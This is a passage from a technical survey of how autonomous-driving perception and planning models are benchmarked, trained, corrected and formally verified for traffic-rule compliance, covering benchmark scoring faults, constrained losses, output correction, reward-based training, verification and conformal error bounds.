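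| Level | Rules in the scene | GPT-5 pro | GPT-5 pro, text instead of images | Qwen3-VL 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One rule | 86.9% | 89.2% | 61.7% |
| 2 | Two about fixed features such as signs | 83.7% | 87.0% | 59.3% |
| 3 | Two about other road users | 72.1% | 77.5% | 57.4% |
| 4 | One of each | 69.8% | 75.8% | 53.2% |
| 5 | Two that conflict | 44.2% | 47.4% | 25.1% |

The small model did no better on conflicts than guessing, which gives 25%. With five rules in a scene, GPT-5 pro's accuracy on conflicts fell to 34.8%. Fine-tuning, step-by-step prompting and access to the rule books raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on conflicts from 35.0% to 60.2%. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

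Scores on questions where rules conflict also depend on who decides the right answer. Ma and colleagues rank pedestrian safety first, then emergency vehicles, officers directing traffic, lights, signs and road markings. This ranking is a rulebook of the kind Censi and colleagues proposed. The sources cited for it are Chinese laws, but the questions also cover the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia.

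A language model wrote the questions, and three models that were also being tested checked them. Human experts reviewed 5% of the accepted questions. In the sample question that Ma and colleagues gave to the question-writing model, an ambulance approaches from behind. The answer key marks "maintain the current speed" as correct, although the explanation below it requires the car to pull over. This could be an isolated mistake in one prompt. Thirty human drivers scored above 98% on 100 questions from each level, which would be very unlikely if many answers were wrong.

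A model can choose the right answer and still drive incorrectly. Alpamayo 1.5, another model that Gao and colleagues tested, writes a sentence of reasoning before every plan. Its plan kept the current speed whether the sentence was about stopping, yielding or going ahead. An assessor should therefore not accept a model's written reasoning as evidence that the car will obey traffic rules.

Ma and colleagues let two end-to-end models drive on 15 short routes with combined rules. UniAD's driving score was 27.6, compared with 45.8 on Bench2Drive, and VAD's was 26.7, compared with 42.4. Each model succeeded on two of the 15 routes (13.3%). The lower scores suggest that the scenes were harder, but these general driving metrics do not check each rule separately, so they cannot show which rules the models broke.

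### When the scoring itself is at fault

Even when the model drives in simulation, its score can partly reflect steering done by the benchmark. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found this problem in Bench2Drive's default controller, which calculates one steering angle towards a point on the model's path and another towards a target point on the route. The controller uses the route angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car has strayed too far. In some scenarios, it did so in more than half of all frames.

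Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this off and repeated the test on a subset of ten routes. They also ran a baseline that uses no sensor data and drives towards the target points at a constant 5 metres per second.

| Model | Controller may replace steering | Model steers alone |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.6 | not tested |

UniAD lost nearly two-thirds of its score, while VAD was unaffected. Under the default settings, a baseline without sensors scored within five points of both. The test covered only ten routes, but such a baseline takes little compute, and every rule test should include one, because a scene does not test a rule if the baseline obeys it as often as the model does.

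The target points were also wrong. In training, UniAD's target point lay a median of about 5 metres ahead, but Bench2Drive placed it a median of 65 metres ahead. Moving it closer raised UniAD's score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3. The two corrections together can reverse a ranking. On the full 220 routes, Ma and colleagues list Bench2Drive scores of 45.8 for UniAD and 42.4 for VAD. With both corrections, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured 37.6 for UniAD and 46.2 for VAD.

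Only these two of the eight models in the study use the default controller, so the steering fault does not explain the high scores of newer models. But it does affect how to interpret the 15-route test of combined rules, which used Bench2Drive's setup. If Ma and colleagues kept the default controller, their result for UniAD partly reflects the controller. For a violation such as crossing a solid line, a tester needs to log both the steering the model's plan called for and the steering the controller applied.

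Bench2Drive's comfort score does not require a car to make progress. It divides a drive into one-second pieces and counts those with gentle motion, so every second a car stands still counts as comfortable. The code also assumes ten frames a second, although CARLA records twenty, and compares angles in degrees with limits in radians, so moving cars almost always fail. Across the eight models, the correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reduced the correlation to 0.06 by correcting the code and scoring each stretch of road instead of each second.

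Other benchmarks besides Bench2Drive have such problems. Gao and colleagues had to correct HUGSIM's controller, which followed the wrong heading. When they replaced Odyssey's controller with one similar to AlpaSim's, their own model passed only 6 of 12 turns it had driven cleanly before. HUGSIM's overall score can also be the same for models that differ greatly in turning. Both garage and WA-JEPA score 0.46, but garage passes 51% of the turns and WA-JEPA passes 68%.

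### Whether simulated images cause the failures

Some models may fail in simulation because they learned from real camera images and would drive better with them. This cannot explain the results on traffic signs, because those planners received no images. It also explains little of the language models' difficulty with conflicting rules. Replacing the images with a written description raised GPT-5 pro's accuracy by two to six points, but its accuracy on conflicts stayed below 50%.

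Gao and colleagues tested whether rendered images caused the driving model garage to fail turns. They gave it both real and rendered frames from the same points along a human driver's path through 14 junctions. With either kind of frame, only four or five of its 182 plans were wrong. On half of these turns, its plans went wrong more often once it drove itself. Rendered images usually look worse the farther the car strays from the human's path, so rendering could still matter there. However, the first wrong plan in a failed turn typically came when the car was closer to that path than it was in turns it completed cleanly. This is good evidence that rendering did not cause garage's failed turns, but it covers only one model in one simulator.

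The red-light results are more open to the objection. A traffic light fills few pixels, so rendering could blur its colour while leaving the road clear. Gao and colleagues did not compare real and rendered lights, so part of the 32 to 59% could come from lights whose colour the models could not detect.

More realistic scenes would help, and *DriveE2E* shows one way to make them. It rebuilds 15 Beijing intersections in CARLA and fills them with 800 traffic scenes taken from 100 hours of roadside video. However, it excludes recordings in which road users scored poorly on traffic-rule compliance. This makes the traffic orderly, but it may also remove situations that could lead a car to break a rule, such as a queue of drivers passing a stopped bus. Testers would still have to add those situations.

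An engineer can often find out whether the images caused a failure by rerunning the scene and giving the planner the true state of the sign or light. If the car still breaks the rule, better images won't help. If it now obeys, either the perception model misread the scene or the rendering was poor, and testing the perception model on real photographs of the same kind of sign or light can show which. An end-to-end model may have no input for the true state, in which case the tester can enlarge or brighten the light in the rendered image and see whether the car stops.

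## Training and correcting models to meet requirements

An engineer whose perception model breaks requirements can retrain it, correct its output, or do both. Retraining requires the model's weights and training data, but correction requires only its output labels and scores, so it also works on a detector from a supplier who discloses nothing else. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia and colleagues tried both methods on their six detectors, which broke a requirement in more than 90% of predictions.

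### A penalty during training

A constrained loss adds a penalty for broken requirements to the usual training error:

penalty = α × Σ (1 − t(r))

The sum runs over all requirements, t(r) is the degree to which the model's scores satisfy requirement r, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty uses degrees because training improves a network in small steps, and "met" or "broken" alone would not show whether a step helped. Fuzzy logic provides these degrees by extending "and", "or" and "not" to values between 0 and 1. For example, if a model gives a light a score of 0.60 for red, "not red" holds to degree 0.40.

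The traffic light requirement becomes "not red or not green", and fuzzy logic has three standard versions of "or". Stoian and colleagues give the formulas for all three. For a light that scores 0.60 for red and 0.55 for green, they work out as follows:

| Version | Degree of satisfaction | Penalty (α = 1) | What the penalty does to the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 − 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.67 | 0.33 | Lowers both, green slightly more |
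| Gödel | max(0.40, 0.45) = 0.45 | 0.55 | Lowers only green |
| Łukasiewicz | min(0.40 + 0.45, 1) = 0.85 | 0.15 | Lowers both equally |

None of these formulas uses the light's true colour. The Gödel version lowers the weaker label's score even if that label is correct, and only the ordinary training error, which compares the scores with human labels, raises it again.

The Łukasiewicz penalty is zero when the two scores add up to 1 or less. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the penalty is enough to prevent a contradiction. At a threshold of 0.4, a light that scores 0.45 for both colours is a contradiction but receives no penalty, so the engineer should consider the car's threshold when choosing a version of the penalty.

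Because the penalty needs no human labels, training can also use unlabelled video. Stoian and colleagues trained RCGRU with a tenth of the ROAD-R labels and reached an f-mAP of 24.49. Adding the product penalty and another tenth of the data, unlabelled, raised this to 27.24, but only when they switched the penalty on after a warm-up period. The benefit shrinks with more labels. With all the labels, only the Łukasiewicz version of the penalty helped, raising f-mAP from 33.39 to 34.42.

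The method needs a lot of memory and slows training. Stoian and colleagues estimate that a straightforward implementation, which stores a value for every label, requirement and candidate box, would take over 100 GiB of memory. Most requirements mention only two labels, so they left out the labels each requirement doesn't mention and needed less than 25 GiB. Even so, *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), which used such penalties on a larger dataset that includes US streets, reports that training took about 2.75 times as long.

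Giunchiglia and colleagues tried penalty weights of 1, 10 and 100, and none of them significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a requirement. The weight of 100 never gave the best accuracy. *HardNet* (2024) notes that, in general, a constrained loss of this kind discourages violations but does not rule them out.

The failure to reduce violations at all is more surprising, and empty boxes probably explain part of it. In the version that Stoian and colleagues describe, the penalty covers all of the roughly 67,000 candidate boxes, nearly all of which contain only background. Under two of the requirements, every box must have an agent and a location, so the penalty pushes scores up on background boxes while the ordinary training error pushes them down. If the ordinary error has the stronger effect, as it should, those scores stay low and the boxes still count as violations. A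 team could avoid this conflict by applying the penalty only to boxes that match a real object.

### Correcting the output

A constrained output changes the model's predicted labels without changing the model itself. Giunchiglia and colleagues treat this as a weighted maximum satisfiability problem. The requirements are hard, so the result must meet all of them. The model's 41 decisions about a box, one for each label, are soft, so they can be overturned, and each has a weight that sets the penalty for doing so. A program called a solver then finds the permitted set of labels with the lowest total penalty.

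Deciding whether a permitted set exists within a given cost is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every possible list of requirements. Each additional label doubles the number of combinations. But ROAD-R is far from the worst case because most of its requirements only exclude a pair of labels, and the solver took about a millisecond at most. If that is the time for one box, correcting 100 boxes one after another could still take a tenth of a second, so a car would have to correct them in parallel or skip the boxes that already comply.

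Giunchiglia and colleagues compared three sets of weights. The simplest gives every label a weight of 1, so the solver changes as few labels as possible. Another uses each label's average precision, which makes reliable labels costly to overturn. The last multiplies average precision by the model's confidence in that particular decision. These are the results for RCGRU:

| Method | f-mAP | Predictions that break a requirement |
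|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.78 | At least 92% |
| Łukasiewicz loss only | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
| Correction only, fewest changes | 30.56 | None |
| Correction only, weighted by average precision | 30.78 | None |
| Correction only, weighted by precision and confidence | 30.78 | None |
| Łukasiewicz loss and weighted correction | 31.81 | None |

The correction removes the violations, and the loss accounts for 1.00 of the 1.03 points gained by combining the two. This small gain should be read with some caution, because each figure is the best result over several penalty weights and thresholds. The same combination lowered SlowFast's f-mAP from 28.79 to 28.56. Changing as few labels as possible reduced the accuracy of all six models by between 0.16 and 0.40 points.

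The published requirements suggest one reason why. Labelling an empty box "car" takes three changes, because a car also needs a location and an action. Labelling it "traffic light" takes one change and satisfies all 243 requirements, because a light needs neither a location nor a colour. If the solver runs on empty boxes, its smallest correction is to report a traffic light where there may be none.

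Weighting by average precision can shift this error to other labels without removing it. Packo's model hardly ever got "emergency vehicle" or "parking area" right, so with its weights the solver can add both labels with almost no penalty, and an empty box could be labeled as an emergency vehicle in a parking area. False reports cannot lower an average precision that is already zero, which may partly explain why the weighted corrections left f-mAP unchanged. An engineer should discard empty boxes before running the correction.

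The guarantee also depends on the threshold. When the solver changes a label, it moves the score to 0.001 beyond the threshold, so at a threshold of 0.5 a green score of 0.55 becomes 0.499. A planner that accepts labels with scores of 0.45 or higher would again receive both red and green.

### A consistent answer can be wrong

Take the light that scored 0.60 for red and 0.55 for green, with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the model's average precision is 0.48 on red lights and 0.50 on green ones. The solver must drop one colour, and the weights determine which:

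| Weights | Cost of dropping red | Cost of dropping green | Colour reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label counts 1 | 1 | 1 | Either, since the costs are equal |
| Average precision | 0.48 | 0.50 | Green |
| Average precision × confidence | 0.288 | 0.275 | Red |
| The same, with red counting ten times | 2.88 | 0.275 | Red |

If the light is actually red, weighting by average precision deletes the correct label and keeps green. The output then meets every requirement, so a violation count would include the case as repaired. A cautious planner that received both colours might have stopped, but one that receives only green has no reason to, so in this case the correction makes the car more dangerous. The perception model should therefore also pass on the original scores and a warning that its original outputs conflicted.

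The obvious fix is to deliberately penalize the two errors unequally, as in the last row. Suppose reporting a red light as green is 100 times as bad as reporting a green light as red, and p is the probability that the light is red. Reporting red is then better whenever 100p > 1 − p, which is true for any p above about 1%. For a light that scored 0.60 for red, p is almost certainly above that, so the solver should keep red whenever red and green conflict.

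This is a good rule, but it covers only contradictions. If the model scores a light 0.45 for red and 0.55 for green, only green passes the threshold, so the rule corrects nothing and the car drives on, although the chance of a red light is probably far above 1%. Giving red a lower threshold, such as 0.2, would catch this case, but the car would also stop needlessly at more green lights, which can lead to rear-end collisions.

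For other contradictions, no single correction is always safe. Suppose a box has the labels for both the car's own light and another lane's light. Keeping "own light" is cautious if the light is red, but if it is green and belongs to the other lane, the car could enter a junction against its own red signal. The penalty for changing a label would therefore have to depend on the other labels in the box, which is not possible with a fixed weight per label.

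Newer methods build the correction into the network, so that training can take it into account. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a final layer that guarantees compliance when each output takes exactly one value from a list. The layer goes through the outputs in an order the engineer chooses and gives each one the highest-scoring value that the requirements and earlier choices still allow.

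The order then determines which labels change, as the weights do in the solver. Suppose a model scores an object 0.51 for "car", 0.49 for "pedestrian" and 0.95 for the action "crossing", which only pedestrians and cyclists can do. If the layer settles the agent first, it keeps "car" and discards "crossing". If it settles the action first, it keeps "crossing" and changes "car" to "pedestrian". Both results meet the requirements, but the self-driving car brakes only in the second case.

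Konathala and colleagues tested the layer on puzzles, not on driving. On the largest path-finding maps, it always found a valid path, while approximate methods found one less than 7% of the time and earlier exact methods timed out. On Sudoku, it completed 66% of boards correctly. Since its output always satisfies the constraints, its answers for the other 34% must have satisfied them and still been wrong.

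### Training perception on the consequences of its errors

Training can also target the errors that endanger the car, whether or not they contradict anything. Liao and colleagues do this by changing how the training error measures overlap. Their ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU) gives each point of the true box a weight:

weight = (distance to the centre of the box / distance to the point)^k

Points nearer to the car than the object's centre get a weight above 1. If a vehicle extends from 10 to 14 metres ahead and the predicted box is the right size but one metre too near or too far, ordinary IoU is 0.6 in both cases. With k set to 3 and only length considered, EC-IoU is 0.67 if the box is too near and 0.52 if it is too far, so training more heavily penalises placing the box too far away, which could make the car brake late.

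When Liao and colleagues added this loss to SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model that still detects objects, the model's collision rate fell by nearly 30%. That figure is an average, and the loss sets no limit on the error for any one vehicle.

An engineer may instead want to train perception on what happens to the whole car. But the detector's output goes through an ordinary planner and a simulator before the outcome is known, and training cannot pass an error backwards through them as it does through a neural network. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by treating each detection as an action and rewarding it according to how the drive turned out.

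They scored drives in CARLA on four rules in the style of the rulebook by Censi and colleagues, but did not rank the rules. The collision rule adds up the square of the car's speed at each moment of contact. The clearance rule measures how many metres short of a safe distance the car is. The other two penalise needless braking and lack of progress, so the detector can't improve its score by reporting phantom obstacles everywhere. When a wrong box led to a violation, training replaced it with the true box and weighted that correction by the violation score, so harmless errors had little effect.

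Training used 100 ten-second drives. Fan and colleagues then tested the detectors on a new map, in clear weather and in fog, which the training had not included. The table compares detectors trained on box accuracy with detectors trained on the rules. Lower violation scores are better.

| Measure | Clear, trained on boxes | Clear, trained on rules | Fog, trained on boxes | Fog, trained on rules |
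|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision score | 42.8 | 25.1 | 303.6 | 47.4 |
| Clearance score | 56.8 | 51.4 | 171.4 | 81.4 |
| Accuracy on objects ahead in the lane | 54% | 84% | 25% | 63% |
| Accuracy on other objects | 66% | 58% | 5% | 40% |

In clear weather, training on the rules made the detector better at detecting objects the car could hit and somewhat worse at detecting the rest. This training had a much larger advantage in fog. Combining the rule and box rewards worked less well, and its collision score in clear weather (45.7) was slightly worse than that of training on boxes alone.

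A collision score above zero means the car was still hitting things. Fan and colleagues prove that their controller breaks none of the four rules, but the proof assumes the controller receives the true scene, which a detector fails to supply. They also don't report how many test drives they ran, and their detector and its 100 drives are small by current standards. The study is best read as an early demonstration that training can use the outcome of a drive to improve perception.

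*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) aims at the same goal by correcting the perception model's output while the car drives. The car was safe in all 54 CARLA scenarios when it received the true scene, but in only 9 when it used a learned perception model. Correction made another 33 scenarios safe. The method uses data to infer which real situations could have produced a given perception output. It guarantees safety only if the actual situation is among those it inferred, which was not the case in the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe.

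### Training the driving model on rules

Developers also train the driving model itself to follow rules, because better perception does not make a planner obey the law. Smirnova and colleagues fine-tuned PlanT-2 on lawful drives, but most of the recent methods use comparisons or rewards.

In preference training, the model receives two paths for the same scene, one of them better. Yang and colleagues give the usual loss:

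loss = −log σ( β × (change in log-probability of the better path − change for the worse path) )

Both changes are relative to the model before this stage, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. With β = 1, a model that doubles the probability of the better path and halves that of the worse one reduces its loss from 0.69 to 0.22. *DriveDPO* (2025) chooses the better path by combining closeness to the human's path with a rule-based safety score, so it can reject paths that look human but are unsafe. In the results that Yang and colleagues collected, DriveDPO scores 90.0 on NAVSIM but completes only 30.6% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. The better path may still run the red light, because a comparison only ranks one path above another.

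Reinforcement learning can reward compliance directly. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the margin by which the car meets a rule as the reward, such as two metres beyond the required following distance. It trains on each rule separately, which avoids weighing the rules against each other but leaves conflicts between them unresolved. The method also needs a reward for progress, because without one the expected reward fell as the car approached its destination.

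Other methods combine many terms in one reward. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), simulated cars lose points for running red lights, speeding, reversing and driving against traffic. To produce a range of driving styles, the training draws the weight of the red-light penalty at random between 0 and 1 and gives it to the model as an input. When the trained model drives, this input is set to 1. Compliance with red lights therefore depends partly on a setting, and an assessor should check that nothing in the released car can change it.

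*DriveReward* (2026) replaces written formulas with a learned model that scores paths, including their legality. Using these scores improved safety but slightly reduced efficiency. However, the scoring model can be wrong about what is legal, and the driving model will learn those errors.

Yang and colleagues warn that a model can raise its combined reward by exploiting an easy component while performing worse on others, and the total does not show that decline. The developer should therefore report each component separately.

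The need for separate figures is clear from Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. They turned parts of the British Highway Code into three checks, on speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Their model receives a camera image and the car's speed and outputs throttle and steering. After an imitation stage, it proposed four actions for each scene, and a program calculated where each would take the car and awarded

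reward = average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules passed − squared distance from the expert's action

An action scored 1 for each rule it met and −1 for each rule it broke, and rules that did not apply were left out. Training then made actions with above-average rewards more likely.

On about 3,600 test images, the overall pass rate rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. Despite the 92.9% pass rate, the model before this training had failed to slow down in every case where it had to give way. After training, the best version slowed down in all of them. On icy roads, compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%. The model had learned to drive too fast on ice during the imitation stage because the expert did. Compliance with the following-distance rule improved much less, and the model still broke that rule about one time in ten.

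These figures do not show that the car drives lawfully. Dagda and colleagues used an open-loop test, and the car passes the give-way check if it begins to slow down, even if it would not stop in time. A separate vision-language model supplies the facts about the scene. If it misses a pedestrian, the test does not apply the rule and records no violation. When driving straight, the trained model brakes in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the other two versions, and the reward has no term for reaching the destination. A closed-loop test that uses CARLA's true scene data and requires the car to finish its route would address these problems.

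Training on rewards has another limit, which matters most for rare rules. The model learns by comparing the actions it tries. If it makes four attempts and drives past a stopped school bus in all of them, they all receive the same rule score, and the model learns nothing about stopping. If it would stop once in a hundred attempts, only about 4% of groups of four would contain a stop. Waiting half a minute behind a bus is harder to find by chance than slowing down slightly for a pedestrian, so the developer has to supply examples of such behaviour before rewards can strengthen it.

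None of these training methods guarantees that the model will obey a rule. Yang and colleagues also describe an approach that leaves the trained model unchanged. The model proposes several paths during the drive, and a separate program selects the best. This is the planner's counterpart to a constrained output. It could enforce a rule if the program had correct information about the scene and at least one path complied. If every proposed path passes the school bus, the program can only choose between violations, so the car also needs a safe manoeuvre that does not come from the model.

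## Proving properties before release and checking them while driving

Training makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. To rule them out, an engineer must prove that a requirement holds for every input in a defined set, and for a perception model, defining that set is the hard part. The easiest set to define is a single image plus every copy of it with slightly changed pixels. Much of the research on verifying neural networks deals with such sets.

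### Proving that small pixel changes do not matter

A network is locally robust at an image if no small change in the pixels alters its output. If x is the image and ε is the largest change allowed at any pixel, the property is

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i: label(x′) = label(x)

Testing cannot prove that a property holds for every slightly altered version of an image, because there are too many versions to check. Even if each pixel could only rise by ε, fall by ε or stay the same, an image of 100 pixels would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ versions. Interval bound propagation avoids checking them one by one by passing a range of values for each pixel through the network instead of a single value.

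Take a network that reads two pixels, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It has two neurons and reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)
h₂ = max(0, a − b)
score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

For this image, h₁ is 1.2, h₂ is 0.4 and the score is 0.3. If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, a lies between 0.75 and 0.85 and b between 0.35 and 0.45. Adding the two smallest values gives a minimum h₁ of 1.10, and adding the two largest gives a maximum of 1.30. h₂ is at its minimum of 0.30 when a is smallest and b is largest, and at its maximum of 0.50 when a is largest and b is smallest. The score is therefore at least 1.10 − 0.50 − 0.5 = 0.10, which is above zero, so the network reports a pedestrian in every altered copy.

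| Largest pixel change | h₁ | h₂ | Score by interval bounds | True range of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.10 to 1.30 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 to 1.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | −0.10 to 0.70 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 to 1.60 | 0.00 to 0.80 | −0.50 to 1.10 | −0.10 to 0.70 |

With changes of up to 0.10, the network is still robust, but the interval method fails to prove it. The method combines the smallest h₁, which requires pixel a to be dark, with the largest h₂, which requires a to be bright, although a can't be both at once. This looseness can make the result inconclusive but never produces a false proof, and it usually grows with every layer. With changes of up to 0.20, the network itself fails, for example at a = 0.8 and b = 0.2.

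An exact method would simplify the formula first. As long as a is larger than b, the score is 2b − 0.5, which gives the true range in the last column. But if a neuron's input could be positive or negative, the verifier has to check two formulas, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Fifty such neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion.

No known method verifies every network quickly, because networks can encode logic puzzles. Suppose a puzzle has yes-or-no variables and clauses such as "a or b or not c". A network can take one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For each clause it adds a term such as min(1, a + b + (1 − c)), and for each variable it subtracts a term such as min(a, 1 − a), which is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. A few neurons can compute each term. The output reaches the number of clauses only if some set of yes-or-no answers satisfies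 every clause, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle fast. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), by Bansal, Kim and colleagues, cites the 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the verification problem is NP-complete even for simple properties.

That result concerns the worst case, and tools do verify some networks. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) analysed a controller with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The controller's input came from a perception network that reads images of 400 by 600 pixels. They estimated that network's errors from test runs instead of analysing it. Two other 2025 studies, described below, also treat their image networks as black boxes, and one of those networks is a version of the detector YOLO11.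 These choices show where researchers who wanted a result about a whole vehicle stopped relying on verification tools, though they do not mark the exact limit of what today's tools can do.

### Why robustness does not mean that pedestrians are detected

Suppose a verifier proves local robustness at all 10,000 images in a test set. The proof covers only a tiny neighbourhood around each image, and the image of the next pedestrian the car meets will almost certainly be outside all of them. If a woman in a dark coat stands in front of a pale wall and moves by one pixel, the pixels along her outline change from perhaps 0.8 to 0.2, which is twelve times the change of 0.05 in the example.

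A network can be robust without being correct. One that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. A real detector that misses someone at dusk may also miss her in every slightly altered copy of the image, in which case the verifier proves only that small changes to the image don't correct the error.

A verifier cannot prove that a detector finds every pedestrian without a mathematical definition of all images that contain one, which nobody has. Engineers can instead model how a camera or lidar forms its data and verify the detector on everything the model can produce. But Geng and colleagues point out that physics-based models leave out effects such as reflected lidar beams. Learned image generators capture more of these effects, but how well they represent the real world is uncertain, and a proof would cover only the images they generate.

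The other methods describe perception by the size or frequency of its errors, without modeling the pixels, and then work out how those errors can affect the car.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a bound on perception error that an engineer can use to prove the safety of the whole vehicle. Suppose a planner brakes for a stationary vehicle once the reported distance falls to D metres, and the car needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The contract requires the reported distance to be within 10% of the true distance. When the reported distance falls to D, the true distance is at least D/1.1, so the car stops in time if D is at least 25.3 metres (ignoring the gap between frames). This proof does not depend on how the perception model works.

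The bound also determines how much earlier than necessary the car may brake. If the reported distance is 10% too short, the car starts to brake at 28.1 metres, five metres earlier than it has to. With a bound of 20%, D rises to 27.6 metres and the car may brake as early as 34.5 metres.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* gives the general definition. Let M(x) be the set of outputs that the contract allows in the true situation x, and R a set of safe situations. The contract has to meet two conditions:

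- **Conformance:** in every situation in R, and in every listed environment such as rain or fog, the perception model's output lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, its next action keeps the car in R.

Engineers can prove correctness from the controller's program and the physics of the car, as researchers have done for a camera-based lane-keeping system. Conformance depends on how the network behaves on real images, so proving it faces the same obstacle as before, and researchers check it on data instead.

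A contract also can't be looked up during a drive, because the car doesn't have access to the true situation. The correction method described earlier therefore uses the contract in reverse. It lists the situations that could have produced the perception model's output, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. If the detector reports a vehicle 30 metres ahead in fog, and the true distance could be between 24 and 33 metres, the controller acts as if it were 24.

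*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* proves that this keeps the car safe under three assumptions. The controller must be safe when it receives the true scene, the list must always include the true situation, and any action that is safe in the riskiest situation must also be safe in the less risky ones. The last assumption suits a car following another along a lane, which is what the study simulated. It would suit a car with a lorry close behind less well, because braking hard might be right for an obstacle 24 metres away but dangerous if the obstacle is really 33 metres away.

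The list comes from a network trained on about 5,000 pairs of true situations and perception outputs, collected in three hours of driving. On test data, the list included the true situation 91.2% of the time, but the proof holds only if it always does. At ten frames a second, the other 8.8% would be nearly one frame every second if the misses were spread evenly. So the 33 scenarios that the method made safe are a good test result, but the proof does not apply to them.

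In the study, corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with the true scene, and none took more than 5.2% longer. But completion time is a weak measure of needless braking, because a car that brakes sharply for nothing and then catches up loses only a few seconds.

### Turning measured errors into a bound

Conformal prediction gives a bound on error with a stated coverage, which is the chance that a new case falls within the bound. An engineer sets aside N drives that played no part in training, known as the calibration data, and records the largest perception error in each. To allow a failure probability of α, the engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

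⌈(N + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose 19 drives had these largest errors in distance, in metres:

0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4, 3.8

For 90% coverage, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the bound is the eighteenth value, 2.4 metres. For 95%, it is the nineteenth value, 3.8 metres. For 99%, the formula gives position 20, but there are only 19 drives. The engineer would need at least 99 drives to get a finite bound at that level.

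The formula follows from ranking the errors. If the new drive resembles the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 18 is at least 18/20. This holds for any perception model and any distribution of errors.

Each data point has to be a whole drive, because neighbouring frames resemble each other far more than frames from different drives. An engineer could instead compute a separate bound for each moment of a drive, but then the bounds' failure probabilities add up. For 50 such bounds to all hold with 95% confidence, each one must hold with 99.9% confidence, which requires at least 999 drives and makes the bounds loose.

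Coverage is also an average over all kinds of drives. If a fifth of drives are at night, a bound that holds in every daytime drive but only half of the night drives has a coverage of 90%. An engineer who needs the bound to hold at night must calibrate on night drives separately.

### From an error bound to the car's path

Reachability analysis computes every position the car could be in at each moment, given its possible starting positions and a bound on perception error. If none of those positions is unsafe, the car is safe for the period the analysis covers.

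Suppose a car starts up to 0.4 metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller removes half the offset that the perception model reports. If the reported offset is wrong by up to 0.2 metres, the true offset after one step is at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 metres. After two steps it is at most 0.25 metres, and this bound then shrinks towards 0.2. If the car stays in its lane whenever its offset is at most 0.5 metres, it therefore never leaves the lane. If the reported offset could be wrong by 0.8 metres, the true offset after one step could be 0.6 metres, and the analysis could not show that the car stays in its lane.

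If errors of 0.8 metres occur only in sharp bends, using that bound on every road would make the analysis fail on straight roads too. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the possible states of the vehicle into regions and compute a separate conformal bound for each. The failure probabilities of the regions must add up to the total allowed. With a total of 5% and five regions, each region could get 1%, or regions with large errors could get more, because a larger share lowers the bound most there. A search program chooses the regions and the split, using different drives from those used to set the bounds. If all the bounds hold in at least 95% of drives, the vehicle stays within the computed positions in at least 95% of drives.

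Geng and colleagues compared this with bounds that depend on time instead of state. They tested both on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill, and on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. The table gives results for the version of each method that produced the smallest set of possible positions, since a smaller set makes safety easier to prove.

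| Measure | Mountain Car, by state | Mountain Car, by time | Racing car, by state | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the computed sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test drives within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Proved distance from the wall | n/a | n/a | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Verification time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

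The sets shrank by 21% for Mountain Car but by only 0.5% for the racing car, whose proved distance from the wall grew by about a centimetre. The racing result covers five seconds of driving on a known track, with no other traffic and a model of the car that leaves out tyre slip. It took more than 200 hours to compute. Steering took up most of that time because the car could only steer fully left or fully right, and the analysis had to follow both paths whenever the error bound allowed either.

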